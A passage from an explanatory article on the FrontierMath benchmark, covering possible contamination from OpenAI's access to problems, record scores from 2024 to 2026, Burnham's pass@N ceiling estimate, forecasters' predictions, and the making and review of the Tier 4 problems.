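and its score on the others would be about 51%. These solve rates are invented, but they give an overall score of 50%, as GPT-5.4 Pro had, and they produce a gap of seven points out of the observed ten. Epoch AI could settle the matter by comparing the two groups within each tier.

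Errors in the problems also complicate the comparison between the two groups, because they may have been more common in one than in the other. When the stored answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly is marked wrong, while a model that had memorised the stored answer would be marked right.

### Checks that don't depend on counting

Mathematicians' reviews of particular solutions provide another kind of evidence. GPT-5.2 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem by Joel Hass, who works on low-dimensional topology and geometry. Hass then suggested a harder version, and the model solved that too. It could not have done so just by memorising the first answer, although knowing the official method might have helped.

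One might also expect a model that had learned the official solutions to follow them. Jay Pantone, who works on analytic combinatorics, found that valid solutions to two of his problems used numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. GPT-5.4 Pro seems to have solved another Tier 4 problem by finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author hadn't known about, which let it skip much of the work. Epoch AI doesn't say whether these problems were among the 28 that OpenAI has. If they were, the unintended methods are evidence against a leak. If they were held out, the solutions only show that the model could solve problems OpenAI had never received.

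Even held-out problems do not stay entirely private when Epoch AI tests a model, because it normally has to send the questions to the developer's computers. It entered the Tier 4 problems for GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website. A dishonest company could search its records for the questions, though it would not find Epoch AI's answers there. This risk applies to every developer that runs its own servers. Epoch AI says it tested DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model, through another company's servers for data security.

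### Developers without access

Access was probably not the main reason for OpenAI's high scores, since Google lacked it and did not fall far behind. In October 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved one fewer Tier 4 problem than GPT-5 Pro did in a single run. That month, Epoch AI put the best single run on Tiers 1 to 3 at 29%. Gemini 3 Pro reached 38% soon afterwards and also set a Tier 4 record, which GPT-5.2 Pro later broke.

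In May 2026 Google DeepMind reported that its AI co-mathematician, a system in which several AI agents work on a problem in parallel and review one another's arguments, had solved 23 of the 48 Tier 4 problems. The score of 48% was a record, ten percentage points above GPT-5.4 Pro's, and the system solved three problems that no earlier system had. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes the test as blind. Epoch AI's staff entered the problems and collected the answers, and the developers saw neither the problems nor the system's working. Google DeepMind paid Epoch AI for the evaluation but did not receive the problems.

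The co-mathematician's score can't be compared directly with GPT-5.4 Pro's, because the co-mathematician had no limit on tokens or on calls to its underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. On its own, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 19%. The result still shows that a company could get the top score on Tier 4 without owning any of the problems.

Comparing the underlying models makes OpenAI's lead look larger, but on Tier 4 its access to problems can't explain all of that lead. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 9 of the 48 problems (19%). Even if all nine were among the 20 held-out problems, which OpenAI had never received, Gemini would have solved 45% of that group, while GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55%. OpenAI's model was therefore ahead by at least two problems on the held-out group. A lead of two could be luck, but the lead would be seven if Gemini's successes were spread evenly between the held-out problems and the rest.

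By October 2025, models had solved 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 at least once. Epoch AI sorted the runs into six groups, mostly by model, and found that 140 of the 165 problems had been solved in at least two groups. Across 32 runs, GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other group had solved. A model with access to the answers should have solved many problems that the others had not. However, several of the other groups also contained OpenAI's models, and a leak could have helped them all, which weakens this evidence.

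ChatGPT Agent, another OpenAI system, solved 14 problems that no other model had solved, over 16 runs that OpenAI carried out and Epoch AI graded. Epoch AI attributes this to web search, which helps with problems that depend on obscure results and which only ChatGPT Agent could use, of the models compared. A leak is another possible explanation, but OpenAI would have had to give the answers to ChatGPT Agent and not to its GPT-5 model, which failed all 14 problems in all 32 of its runs.

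A benefit from access remains most plausible on Tiers 1 to 3, where OpenAI has more than four-fifths of the solutions. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports scores on these tiers of 52.4% for GPT-5.5 Pro, 43.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 36.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic had no access to the private problems, yet its model was less than nine points behind. GPT-5.4 Pro had a similar gap between its overall score of 50% and its 42% on held-out problems, so a suspicious reader could attribute OpenAI's whole lead over Anthropic to access. But the held-out problems are a harder mix, which could also explain GPT-5.4 Pro's lower score on them. Claude's score on those 53 problems would help to separate the two explanations. If Claude also did about ten points worse on them than on the rest, the cause would be their difficulty, because Anthropic had no solutions to learn from.

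## The case that rising scores show real progress

The best score on Tiers 1 to 3 rose from 2% in November 2024 to about 94% in September 2026. OpenAI's access to the problems can't explain the whole rise, since Google's models improved quickly without it. The simplest explanation is that AI became much better at this kind of mathematics, faster than most people had predicted. Todd (2026) takes this view in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, after comparing 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened.

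### The scores

| Date | Model | Version | Who ran the test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Before v1 | Epoch AI | 2% |
| April 2025 | o3 | v1 | Epoch AI | About 10% |
| April 2025 | o4-mini | v1 | Epoch AI | Up to 19% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, smaller token budget | v1 | Epoch AI | 25% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5, larger token budget | v1 | Epoch AI | 29% |
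| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | v1 | Epoch AI | 38% |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | v1 | Epoch AI | 50% |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | v1 | OpenAI | 52.4% |
| Mid-2026 | Leading models | v2 | Not stated | 87–89% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | v2 | Not stated | About 94% |

Here v1 means the 290 private problems before the June 2026 correction, and v2 means the 285 that Epoch AI has used since. o3 never held the record on Epoch AI's tests, but OpenAI had announced a score of 25% for a preview version of the model.

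The v1 rows are the best evidence of progress. Epoch AI measured o4-mini at 19% and GPT-5.4 Pro at 50% on the same problems, less than 14 months apart. That 31-point gap can't be luck, because its standard error is about 3.7 percentage points. The faulty problems can't explain it either, since both models faced the same ones. The step from 52% to 87% is harder to interpret, because some of it comes from the correction rather than better models.

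A score of 94% on v2 leaves about 17 of the 285 problems unsolved. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* ranked two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, at the top of its capabilities index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Tiers 1 to 3 can hardly rank such models any more, a problem researchers call saturation. The standard error at 94% is 1.4 points, so a two-point lead would be weak evidence that one model is better than another.

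### What drove the rise

Developers publish few details of how they train their best models, so outsiders can't tell exactly how much each cause contributed to the gain. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" without saying how much each contributed to mathematics. Pre-training is the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Todd lists four drivers of recent progress in general: pre-training, reinforcement learning, test-time compute, and scaffolds that let a model work as an agent. In March 2025 he argued that all four would keep working through 2028, and so far they have.

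The scores are consistent with reinforcement learning having played an important role. In November 2024 the reasoning model o1-preview did no better than ordinary language models, but every later model in the table is a reasoning model. This is only a correlation, and developers were also building larger models and finding better training data.

Longer answers also helped, but their effect is hard to separate from that of reinforcement learning, because models learn to use a long chain of thought well through that training. For example, a model that can't recognise its own mistakes gains little from another 50,000 tokens.

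Tools are a less likely cause of the rise, although they do raise scores. Epoch AI already let o3-mini run Python in early 2025, when the model scored 11%, and still gives models the same kind of Python tool. Later models may have used it better. Epoch AI's standard test does not allow web search, which could otherwise have raised scores.

### The larger token budget

In November 2025, Epoch AI changed one condition in the models' favour by raising its token budget tenfold, because models were hitting the old limit more and more often. It then re-ran a selection of recent strong models under the new rules.

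The larger budget made little difference to GPT-5, whose score rose by four points, or roughly one standard error. The effect could be larger for a model that uses more tokens. But all the v1 scores from Gemini 3 Pro onwards came after the budget increased, so the increase can't explain the climb from 38% to 50%.

Google's models are another check. Epoch AI measured a June 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 10%, but it lost 21 problems to technical failures. If it had solved all of them, it would have scored about 17%. Adding the four points that GPT-5 gained from the larger budget brings that to 21%, still 17 points behind Gemini 3 Pro, which also lost ten problems to technical failures. Most of the gain between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro must therefore have come from the model itself.

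### Thirty-two runs of GPT-5

In an October 2025 study, Epoch AI's Greg Burnham examined how many FrontierMath problems the models of the time could solve at all, given enough attempts. He had read that the share of problems a model solves at least once in N runs, called pass@N, tends to grow in proportion to the logarithm of N, so each doubling of the number of runs would add the same amount. GPT-5's first doubling added 5.4 percentage points. At that rate, about 13 doublings, or some 9,000 runs, would take it from 29% to 100%, and FrontierMath would already have been close to finished.

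To find out, he ran GPT-5 on the benchmark 32 times. Epoch AI also had 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent:

| Runs (N) | GPT-5 pass@N | Gain from doubling | ChatGPT Agent pass@N | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | – | 27% | – |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 | 34% | 6.9 |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 | 40% | 5.9 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 | 45% | 4.8 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 | 49% | 4.0 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 | – | – |

Each doubling of the number of runs adds about one point less than the previous doubling. If that continued, going from 32 runs to 64 would add half a point to GPT-5's total, and further runs would add nothing. Burnham estimated, in round numbers, that GPT-5 would never get past 50%. For ChatGPT Agent, the next gains would be 3, 2 and 1 points, or about six in total.

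He then pooled all of Epoch AI's runs from every model, which together had solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. The remaining gains for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent would add about 7 percentage points if they fell on entirely different problems, bringing the total to 64%. He allowed another 6 points for all the other models, for a ceiling of 70%. He chose generous assumptions, so he expected the true figure to be lower.

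Burnham acknowledged that the extrapolation is rough. A curve that rises very slowly without ever stopping would look much the same over 32 runs. He had also meant to test GPT-5 at its "high" reasoning setting, but because of a software bug he tested it at "medium". Under the old token budget, "high" scored 27% and "medium" 25%, so the ceiling for "high" might be a few points higher.

Burnham's allowance for errors turned out to be much less accurate. Epoch AI had originally estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty, and in October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%. Burnham assumed 10% to be safe and concluded that the remaining 20% were probably too hard for the models of the time. Epoch AI later found errors in 42% of the whole benchmark, and some of the problems that had looked too hard for any model were in fact faulty.

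### Ten steps with an even chance

A model that fails a problem 32 times may still have a small chance of solving it. Burnham illustrated this with a crude model in which a problem takes k steps and the AI gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of solving the problem in one run is then

pᵏ

If a problem takes ten steps and the model has an independent one-half chance of getting each right, its chance of solving the problem in one run is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. By the pass@N formula given earlier, the chance of at least one success is 3% with 32 runs and reaches 50% at about 709. Burnham would still have counted such a problem as within reach, since the model can do every step and only needs to get all ten right in the same run.

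Even Burnham's additional check, 100 more attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, could easily have missed problems of this kind. If all ten had been ten-step problems with a 50% chance of success at each step, 1,000 attempts would still have produced no solutions 38% of the time. The check does rule out the possibility that GPT-5 could solve many of the unsolved problems once in every hundred tries, which is all Burnham said it did.

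The formula also suggests how scores can rise very quickly. For a problem of ten steps:

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of solving the problem in one run |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a model improves from 50% to 90% on each step of a ten-step problem, it makes a fifth as many mistakes per step, and its chance of solving the whole problem rises more than 350-fold, from about 0.1% to 35%. Judged by the score alone, a hopeless problem suddenly looks fairly ordinary, but the model needs no new kind of ability to make this jump. Real problems don't always fit this calculation. If one step depends on an idea the model never has, it will fail the problem however much it improves on the other nine.

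### More reliable, or able to solve more?

Burnham proposed judging later scores by whether a new model solved problems beyond the 165 that at least one model had already solved. He would call that a meaningful advance in capability, while gains only within the 165 would mean the model was more reliable.

Scores could have risen a lot through better reliability alone. GPT-5 solved about 85 problems in an average run but 134 at least once in 32 runs, so it solved the problems within its ability only about 63% of the time. A model that always solved all 165 problems would have scored 57%, twice the October 2025 record. Reaching 70% would have required solving another 38.

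GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% is about 145 problems. It solved more problems in one run than GPT-5 had in 32 runs, so at least ten or so of its successes were on problems GPT-5 had failed every time. It also solved more than Burnham had estimated GPT-5 could with unlimited attempts. But AI models had already solved 165 problems, more than the 145 that GPT-5.4 Pro solved or the 152 that GPT-5.5 Pro solved, so both models could in principle have reached their scores without solving any problem new to AI.

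The 94% score can't be explained that way. It amounts to about 268 problems, at least 103 more than all models together had solved by October 2025. Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 in between. It is unlikely, though numerically possible, that the whole increase came from corrections that made faulty problems solvable. For that to be true, at least 103 of the 123 corrected problems would have to be ones that no model had previously got right, and the models would have to have learned to solve nothing else in eleven months.

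The evidence of new solutions is more direct on Tier 4, the harder set. Epoch AI reported that GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem that no earlier model had solved, and that the ordinary GPT-5.4 solved another in ten additional runs. GPT-6 Astra solved the last unsolved Tier 4 problem in September 2026, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026). So the models became more reliable and also learned to solve new problems. The records up to early 2026 could be due more to reliability than to new solutions, while the later ones required a good deal of both.

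Burnham's ceiling applied to the models of October 2025, so newer models passing it doesn't prove him wrong. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI quoted his comment on the model: "end of one era, start of another."

### What forecasters expected

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes an AI Digest survey in which 421 people predicted the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025. Their median answer was 40% and the result was 40.7%, so they did not generally underestimate progress. The respondents were not typical, since half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. They also had some luck, because many knew about o3's announced 25% and may have started from it, although no model matched that score in Epoch AI's own tests until August.

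Another group of forecasters was far too optimistic. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) had a median forecast of 65.7%, with the middle half of the forecast between 52% and 78%. Only 15 people took part, so the figure deserves less weight than the survey.

Longer-range forecasts were less accurate, and they erred in the other direction. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked 339 experts from industry, academia and policy what AI would score on FrontierMath by 2030. The median expert said 75%, the median member of the public said 50%, and 23% of the experts expected 90% or more. Todd joined the same panel in August 2025 and forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030.

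At about the same time, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* made a much bolder projection by extrapolating the record scores on several benchmarks. Its FrontierMath curve reached 70% in the first half of 2026.

| Forecast | For | Predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 15 forecasters | End of 2025 | 65.7% | 40.7% |
| AI Digest, 421 forecasters | End of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Epoch AI's projection | First half of 2026 | 70% | 52% on v1, 87–89% on v2 by mid-2026 |
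| Todd | End of 2026 | 32% | About 94% by September 2026 |
| Murphy and colleagues, public | 2030 | 50% | About 94% by September 2026 |
| Murphy and colleagues, experts | 2030 | 75% | About 94% by September 2026 |

The correction complicates some of these comparisons, because everyone was predicting scores on a benchmark with faulty problems. On v1, Epoch AI's projection was too high and the experts' 75% forecast had not yet come true. On v2, Epoch AI's projection was too low and the experts' forecast was years too late. Todd's forecast of 32% was too low on either version. Gemini 3 Pro passed that score three months after he made the forecast and 13 months before its deadline.

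In December 2024, traders on the prediction market Manifold gave a 20% chance that a model would reach 80% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. A model did, but a single event with a one-in-five chance is weak evidence that the traders were badly wrong.

Tao said the hardest problems would resist AI "for several years at least." Less than two years later, GPT-6 Astra had solved more than 60% of the roughly 45 problems that were in Tier 3 in November 2024, even assuming that all 17 or so problems it missed were among them.

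### Why the slow forecasts were slow

Todd gives two reasons for his mistake. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. He therefore often forecast something halfway between the old rate and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also hadn't fully appreciated what steady progress looks like on a benchmark. He writes that a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size of step as one from 10% to 20%, not one from 10% to 12%.

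That rule can't hold at high scores, because a score of 60% can't double. Epoch AI instead based its projection on a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts slowly, is steepest in the middle and flattens as it approaches 100%. In the standard version of this curve, the odds of solving a problem, s/(1 − s) for a score s, grow by the same factor every month.

The record was 2% in early November 2024 and 40.7% at the end of 2025. The odds therefore rose from 0.02/0.98 = 0.0204 to 0.407/0.593 = 0.686, a factor of about 34 in 14 months, or 1.285 per month. After five more months they would be

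0.686 × 1.285⁵ = 2.4

which corresponds to a score of 2.4/3.4, or about 71%, at the end of May 2026. After twelve months the same calculation gives 93%. A straight line through the same two scores would give only 74% at the end of 2026.

This curve is drawn through only two points, the first from a test with a limit of 10,000 tokens per answer, and it is easy to choose the right curve in hindsight. But someone who had tried the calculation in August 2025, when GPT-5's 25% was the latest record, would have predicted about 98% for the end of 2026, which is perhaps a little high but much closer than 32%.

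Epoch AI based its projection only on the dates and the record scores, with no information about training or computing power, and wrote that the real uncertainty was larger than the 90% range it printed. It also said that errors in a benchmark's answer key could make a perfect score impossible, but didn't expect this to affect the fit much.

Todd concludes that the general public and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. His conclusion fits the FrontierMath forecasts for 2026 and beyond, but not those for 2025, when the AI Digest respondents were almost exactly right and the Metaculus forecast was 25 points too high.

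### Better models or easier problems

AI models can solve problems sooner than forecast because the models improved faster than expected or because the problems were easier than they looked. Epoch AI raised the second possibility in the same report as its projection, noting that brute force may work on problems with numerical answers.

If easy problems were the main reason, FrontierMath should have stood out from other benchmarks. It didn't. Epoch AI gives these results for the same survey:

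| Benchmark | Task | When people made forecasts | End of 2025 | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 2% | 40.7% | 40% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software faults | 55% | 80.9% | 88% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity contests | 35% | 82% | 62% |
| OSWorld | Using a computer | 24.5% | 72.6% | 60% |

Scores on all four benchmarks rose by 25 to 48 points, and any shortcuts in FrontierMath problems wouldn't help a model operate a spreadsheet. Epoch AI found that models that do better on one of these benchmarks tend to do better on the others, perhaps because all of them depend partly on the same general ability. These results make it unlikely that FrontierMath scores rose mostly because of something peculiar to that benchmark, though they don't prove that its problems were as hard as people thought.

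However, AI may have improved faster at mathematics than at some other skills. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on its mathematics index in September 2026, but scored 164 on the software engineering index, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Anthropic's models had long done better at software than at mathematics relative to their overall level, though by May 2026 the gap in mathematics had shrunk to within a point. Developers could be causing such differences by training harder on some skills than on others. A FrontierMath score that rises for this reason still reflects a real gain in solving such problems, but it is a poor measure of how fast AI is improving at everything else.

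## Tier 4, the harder set added in 2025

On 21 December 2024, the day after OpenAI announced o3's score of 25%, Epoch AI announced a fourth tier of harder problems. o3 had probably solved few of the roughly 45 problems in Tier 3, but after one or two more gains that large, Epoch AI would have had almost no problems left that could distinguish between strong models.

Epoch AI also wanted the new problems to be closer to real research, and described the set as a way to measure AI's progress towards doing research by itself in the major fields of mathematics. *AI co-mathematician* quotes Epoch AI's description of the 50 problems as "short-term research projects" by professors and postdocs, some of which AI might not solve for decades.

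### Paying for problems that beat a model

Scientific American reported in *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* that contributors signed a nondisclosure agreement and could discuss the problems only on the messaging app Signal, to keep the text out of training data. It also reported that they earned $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini couldn't solve. Contributors to the first three tiers had earned roughly $300 to $1,000 per problem. If all 50 problems in Tier 4 earned the full sum, they cost $375,000, compared with at most about $300,000 for the 300 earlier problems.

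Yang-Hui He, a mathematician who joined the project in 2025, recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that the aim was to write problems that a professional mathematician would work on, or would hand to a collaborator, an advanced postdoc or an exceptionally gifted graduate student. He also recalls that every answer had to be a single exact number of at least about 20 digits.

The payment rule also made the set especially hard for o4-mini, whose first score on Tier 4 was low partly because of how the problems were selected. Suppose authors write 100 draft problems, and o4-mini and a rival model can each solve 20 of them, with 10 in common. If the authors throw out the 20 that o4-mini solves, 80 remain. o4-mini then scores zero, while its equally good rival still solves 10 of the 80, or 12.5%. Real models are less consistent, and one can fail a problem when the author tests it but solve it in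 a later run. That may be why o4-mini still solved three of the finished problems.

### The weekend in Berkeley

Work on the problems was going slowly, so Epoch AI invited 30 mathematicians to Berkeley, California, for the weekend of 17 and 18 May 2025. Epoch AI's *2025 FrontierMath Symposium* lists five judges, one for each field: Sergei Gukov for topology, Paata Ivanisvili for analysis, Ken Ono for number theory, Igor Pak for combinatorics and Ravi Vakil for algebraic geometry.

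Epoch AI asked each participant to bring a draft problem that tested mastery of a technique from their own research. Participants would then work with colleagues in neighbouring fields to make the drafts harder for AI to solve. The judges would assess these problems along with those from earlier in the project and give a prize for the best one, based partly on how long they expected a problem to remain unsolved by AI.

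Scientific American reports that the participants worked in groups of six and spent two days looking for problems that they could solve and o4-mini could not. They found ten. If all ten went into Tier 4, a fifth of its problems came from that weekend.

The article presents the meeting as a contest the mathematicians nearly lost. It relies mainly on the account of Ono, who gave o4-mini what he called an open question in number theory and "a good Ph.D.-level problem". The model spent two minutes on the related literature, then wrote that it would try a simpler version first. About ten minutes after it started, it gave a correct solution and added that no citation was necessary because it had computed the mystery number itself. Ono found this frightening, and early on Sunday he warned the other participants on Signal.

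The meeting was not very secret, since Epoch AI had a public website with the date, the city and the judges' names. Only the problems were confidential. Ono's question probably had no published answer, but it can't have been open in the usual sense, because participants had to pose problems they could solve, and he recognised the model's answer as correct. Live Science's reprint, *AI outsmarted 30 of the world's top mathematicians at secret meeting*, keeps an earlier wording in which o4-mini could answer some of "the world's" hardest solvable problems. Scientific American's page now has "the field's".

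Ono also worked as a freelance consultant for Epoch AI, and *Calabi-Yau at 50* mentions that he left academia in December 2025 for Axiom, an AI mathematics start-up. His ties and enthusiasm are reasons to treat the one striking session he described as an example of o4-mini at its best, but not to doubt what he saw.

The story is consistent with o4-mini's poor score two months later, because a draft the model solved in front of its author earned no reward and was unlikely to enter the set. Yang-Hui He was also impressed and compared the model to a very good graduate student. But he told Scientific American that it had mastered "proof by intimidation", meaning it stated everything so confidently that people might believe it without checking.

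### A problem of Ono's

Epoch AI has published two Tier 4 problems, and one of them is Ono's. *Calabi-Yau at 50* reproduces a version of it and remarks that mathematicians outside analytic and algebraic number theory can't even make sense of the question. It starts with two infinite expressions in a complex number q, a sum and a product:

F = 1 + q/(1 + q)² + q⁴/((1 + q)²(1 + q²)²) + …

G = (1 − q)(1 − q)/(1 + q) × (1 − q²)(1 − q³)/(1 + q²) × (1 − q³)(1 − q⁵)/(1 + q³) × …

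F is one of the "mock theta functions" that the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan described in a letter in 1920, shortly before he died. The problem defines a prime ℓ₁ as the smallest one that meets four conditions from number theory, and a second prime ℓ₂ as a quantity called the class number that appears in one of them. It then asks what happens to

F − G + F/G − G/F

as q approaches a certain point on the unit circle, which depends on the two primes. The final answer is a whole number of about 70 digits that the solver calculates from this limit.

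The primes are 227 and 5. (131 and 179 meet three of the conditions but fail the fourth.) With 227 and 5, q approaches a number ζ whose 20th power is 1. Near ζ, both F and G grow without bound, but their difference stays finite. Their ratio therefore tends to 1, so F/G and G/F cancel and only F − G matters.

Ramanujan had noticed that such differences stay finite. Ono, with Amanda Folsom and Robert Rhoades, later found an exact formula for the limit. In this case it is a sum of ten terms, for n from 0 to 9:

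−4 × Σ (1 + ζ)²(1 + ζ²)² … (1 + ζⁿ)² ζⁿ⁺¹

Computer algebra can do the rest. The problem is very hard for anyone who doesn't know the formula, because they would have to rediscover a research result. Someone who knows it has to find the two primes, see that the ratios cancel and write a short program. Ono's problem tests a technique from his own research, as Epoch AI had asked for in Berkeley. It also rewards knowledge of the literature in the way Daniel Litt described. One published sample can't show how many of the 48 private problems are like this.

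### Weeks, months and fifty years

Epoch AI said that Tier 4 problems can take experts weeks, whereas it had estimated hours or days for the earlier tiers.

Bartosz Naskręcki of Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań, who wrote one of the problems, told Research in Poland (2025) that he had put all the expert knowledge from his years of study and work into it. According to Polskie Radio, his written solution fills 13 pages. He thought even a specialist with a doctorate would need at least a month just to find an approach to one of the problems, and he doubted that any mathematician could solve all 50.

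The story became exaggerated as it was retold. According to the summary in NDTV's *"Deeply Impressed": Polish Researcher Stunned After AI Cracks 20-Year Math Problem*, the problem took nearly 20 years to design. Polskie Radio reported that Naskręcki drew on expertise from 15 years of research, which is much more plausible for a problem he wrote on commission for a new benchmark.

Igor Pak of the University of California, Los Angeles, gave the longest estimate. Wolf quotes him as saying that some problems would be solved within 5 or 10 years, while AI might not solve others "for the next 50 years". Pak probably meant Tier 4, since he judged its combinatorics problems, but Wolf doesn't specify the tier and places the quotation after Tao's comment about Tier 3.

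These are all guesses by people who wrote or judged the problems. An author who already knows how to solve a problem has to imagine how long someone else would take, and may greatly overestimate the time needed by a model already trained on the relevant theory.

### From 3 problems solved to 40

| Date | Model or system | Version | Solved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini (high) | v1 | 3 of 48 | 6% |
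| October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | v1 | 5 of 48 | 10% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | v1 | 6 of 48 | 13% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | v1 | 9 of 48 | 19% |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | v1 | 15 of 48 | 31% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | v1 | 18 of 48 | 38% |
| May 2026 | AI co-mathematician | v1 | 23 of 48 | 48% |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | v2 | About 31 of 41 | About 75% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | v2 | 36 of 41 | 88% |
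| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | v2 | 40 of 41 | 98% |

The v2 counts are the whole numbers that fit the published percentages. Wolf reports that in July 2025 most leading models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-3 and GPT-4.1, solved none of the problems.

The systems were tested under different conditions. Epoch AI ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website because the model kept timing out on its usual scaffold. The co-mathematician, Google DeepMind's team of AI agents, had up to 48 hours for each problem and no token limit. Three of Gemini 3 Pro's 48 attempts failed for technical reasons, and Epoch AI marked them wrong. GPT-5 Pro had lost credit for one problem because of the grading fault mentioned earlier. Differences of one or two places in the table therefore mean little, but these factors could not account for the difference between 3 solved problems and 23.

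More attempts could still make up for a weaker model. Epoch AI ran the ordinary GPT-5.4 ten times at its highest reasoning setting, and it solved 38% of the problems at least once, the same share that GPT-5.4 Pro solved in one run.

Epoch AI's count of the Tier 4 problems that any model had ever solved shows whether models were solving new problems or only becoming more reliable on ones that AI could already solve. The count rose from 9 in October 2025 to 17 in January 2026 and 20 in March. The co-mathematician then solved 23 problems, including three that no system had solved before, but missed two that other systems had solved. Other systems must therefore have already solved 22 problems, the 20 that it also solved and the two that it missed, and its three new solutions raised the total to 25.

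| Date | Best single system | Solved in that run | Ever solved by any system |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 6 | 9 |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 15 | 17 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 18 | 20 |
| May 2026 | AI co-mathematician | 23 | 25 |

From January on, the best system solved about nine-tenths of the Tier 4 problems that any AI had ever solved. Solving the rest would have added only two problems to its score, so nearly all later gains had to come from problems that no model had solved before. On Tiers 1 to 3, by contrast, the records of early 2026 could have come entirely from models solving previously solved problems more reliably.

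The jump in scores between v1 and v2 is harder to judge because Epoch AI corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed 7 on 12 June 2026. If the co-mathematician's 23 solved problems were all left unchanged and it could also solve the 12 corrected ones, it would have scored 35 out of 41, or 85%, on the new version without improving at all. That is an extreme case, but the rise from 48% to 88% may partly reflect the changes to the problems rather than better models.

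Claude Fable 5's score comes from Epoch AI's own tests. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that both models ran on Epoch AI's standard scaffold at their maximum reasoning effort. As recently as early 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4.

GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% comes from OpenAI, which also lists 83.0% for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 73.2% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI doesn't specify who ran this test. It says in a general note that it ran the evaluations of its own models, but 97.6% corresponds to solving 40 of the 41 private problems in Tier 4, and OpenAI had never received the 20 of those that were held out. Epoch AI therefore probably ran the test or at least supplied the result. OpenAI also says in the note that each score is the highest at any effort setting. This slightly raises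 every model's score in the table, because the best of several runs benefits from luck.

### What the authors thought of the solutions

Some of the problems' authors read the models' solutions, and their verdicts are the best evidence of how well the models reasoned.

Joel Hass devised a harder version of his topology problem after seeing GPT-5.2 Pro's solution, and the model solved that version too. It would probably have failed the harder version if it had reached its first answer by luck, or by an assumption that happened to hold in that one case.

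Ken Ono reviewed a solution to one of his own problems. GPT-5.2 had solved the problem at its highest reasoning setting, and GPT-5.2 Pro later solved it too. Epoch AI reports that Ono's review was generally favourable, but he found the written explanation somewhat lacking in rigour. A journal referee would probably have sent it back for revision. The number theorist Dan Romik was impressed by the solution to his problem, but Epoch AI gave no details.

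GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 each solved one of Jay Pantone's two problems, and GPT-5.2 Pro later solved both, using valid but unintended numerical shortcuts, as he noted. A familiar shortcut of this kind is to calculate an unknown constant to many decimal places and have a program search for a matching exact expression. For example, a program can quickly match 3.14626436994… to √2 + √3. A match to 50 digits is overwhelming evidence but not a proof, and it may not show why the answer is true. Requiring 20 or more digits doesn't prevent this, because the exact expression can be calculated to as many digits as the problem requires.

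The 2011 preprint that GPT-5.4 Pro apparently found was another way to avoid the intended work. Mathematicians often look for such papers, and finding the right one is a research skill. But the problem then measured the model's command of the literature instead of what the author had intended.

Naskręcki's problem was the one the ordinary GPT-5.4 solved during its extra runs. NDTV reports one success in 11 attempts and quotes Naskręcki as "deeply impressed". With so few attempts, the model's true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 40%. One success may be enough for a mathematician who wants the answer once and can check it, but the model would usually fail the problem on a benchmark that counts single runs.

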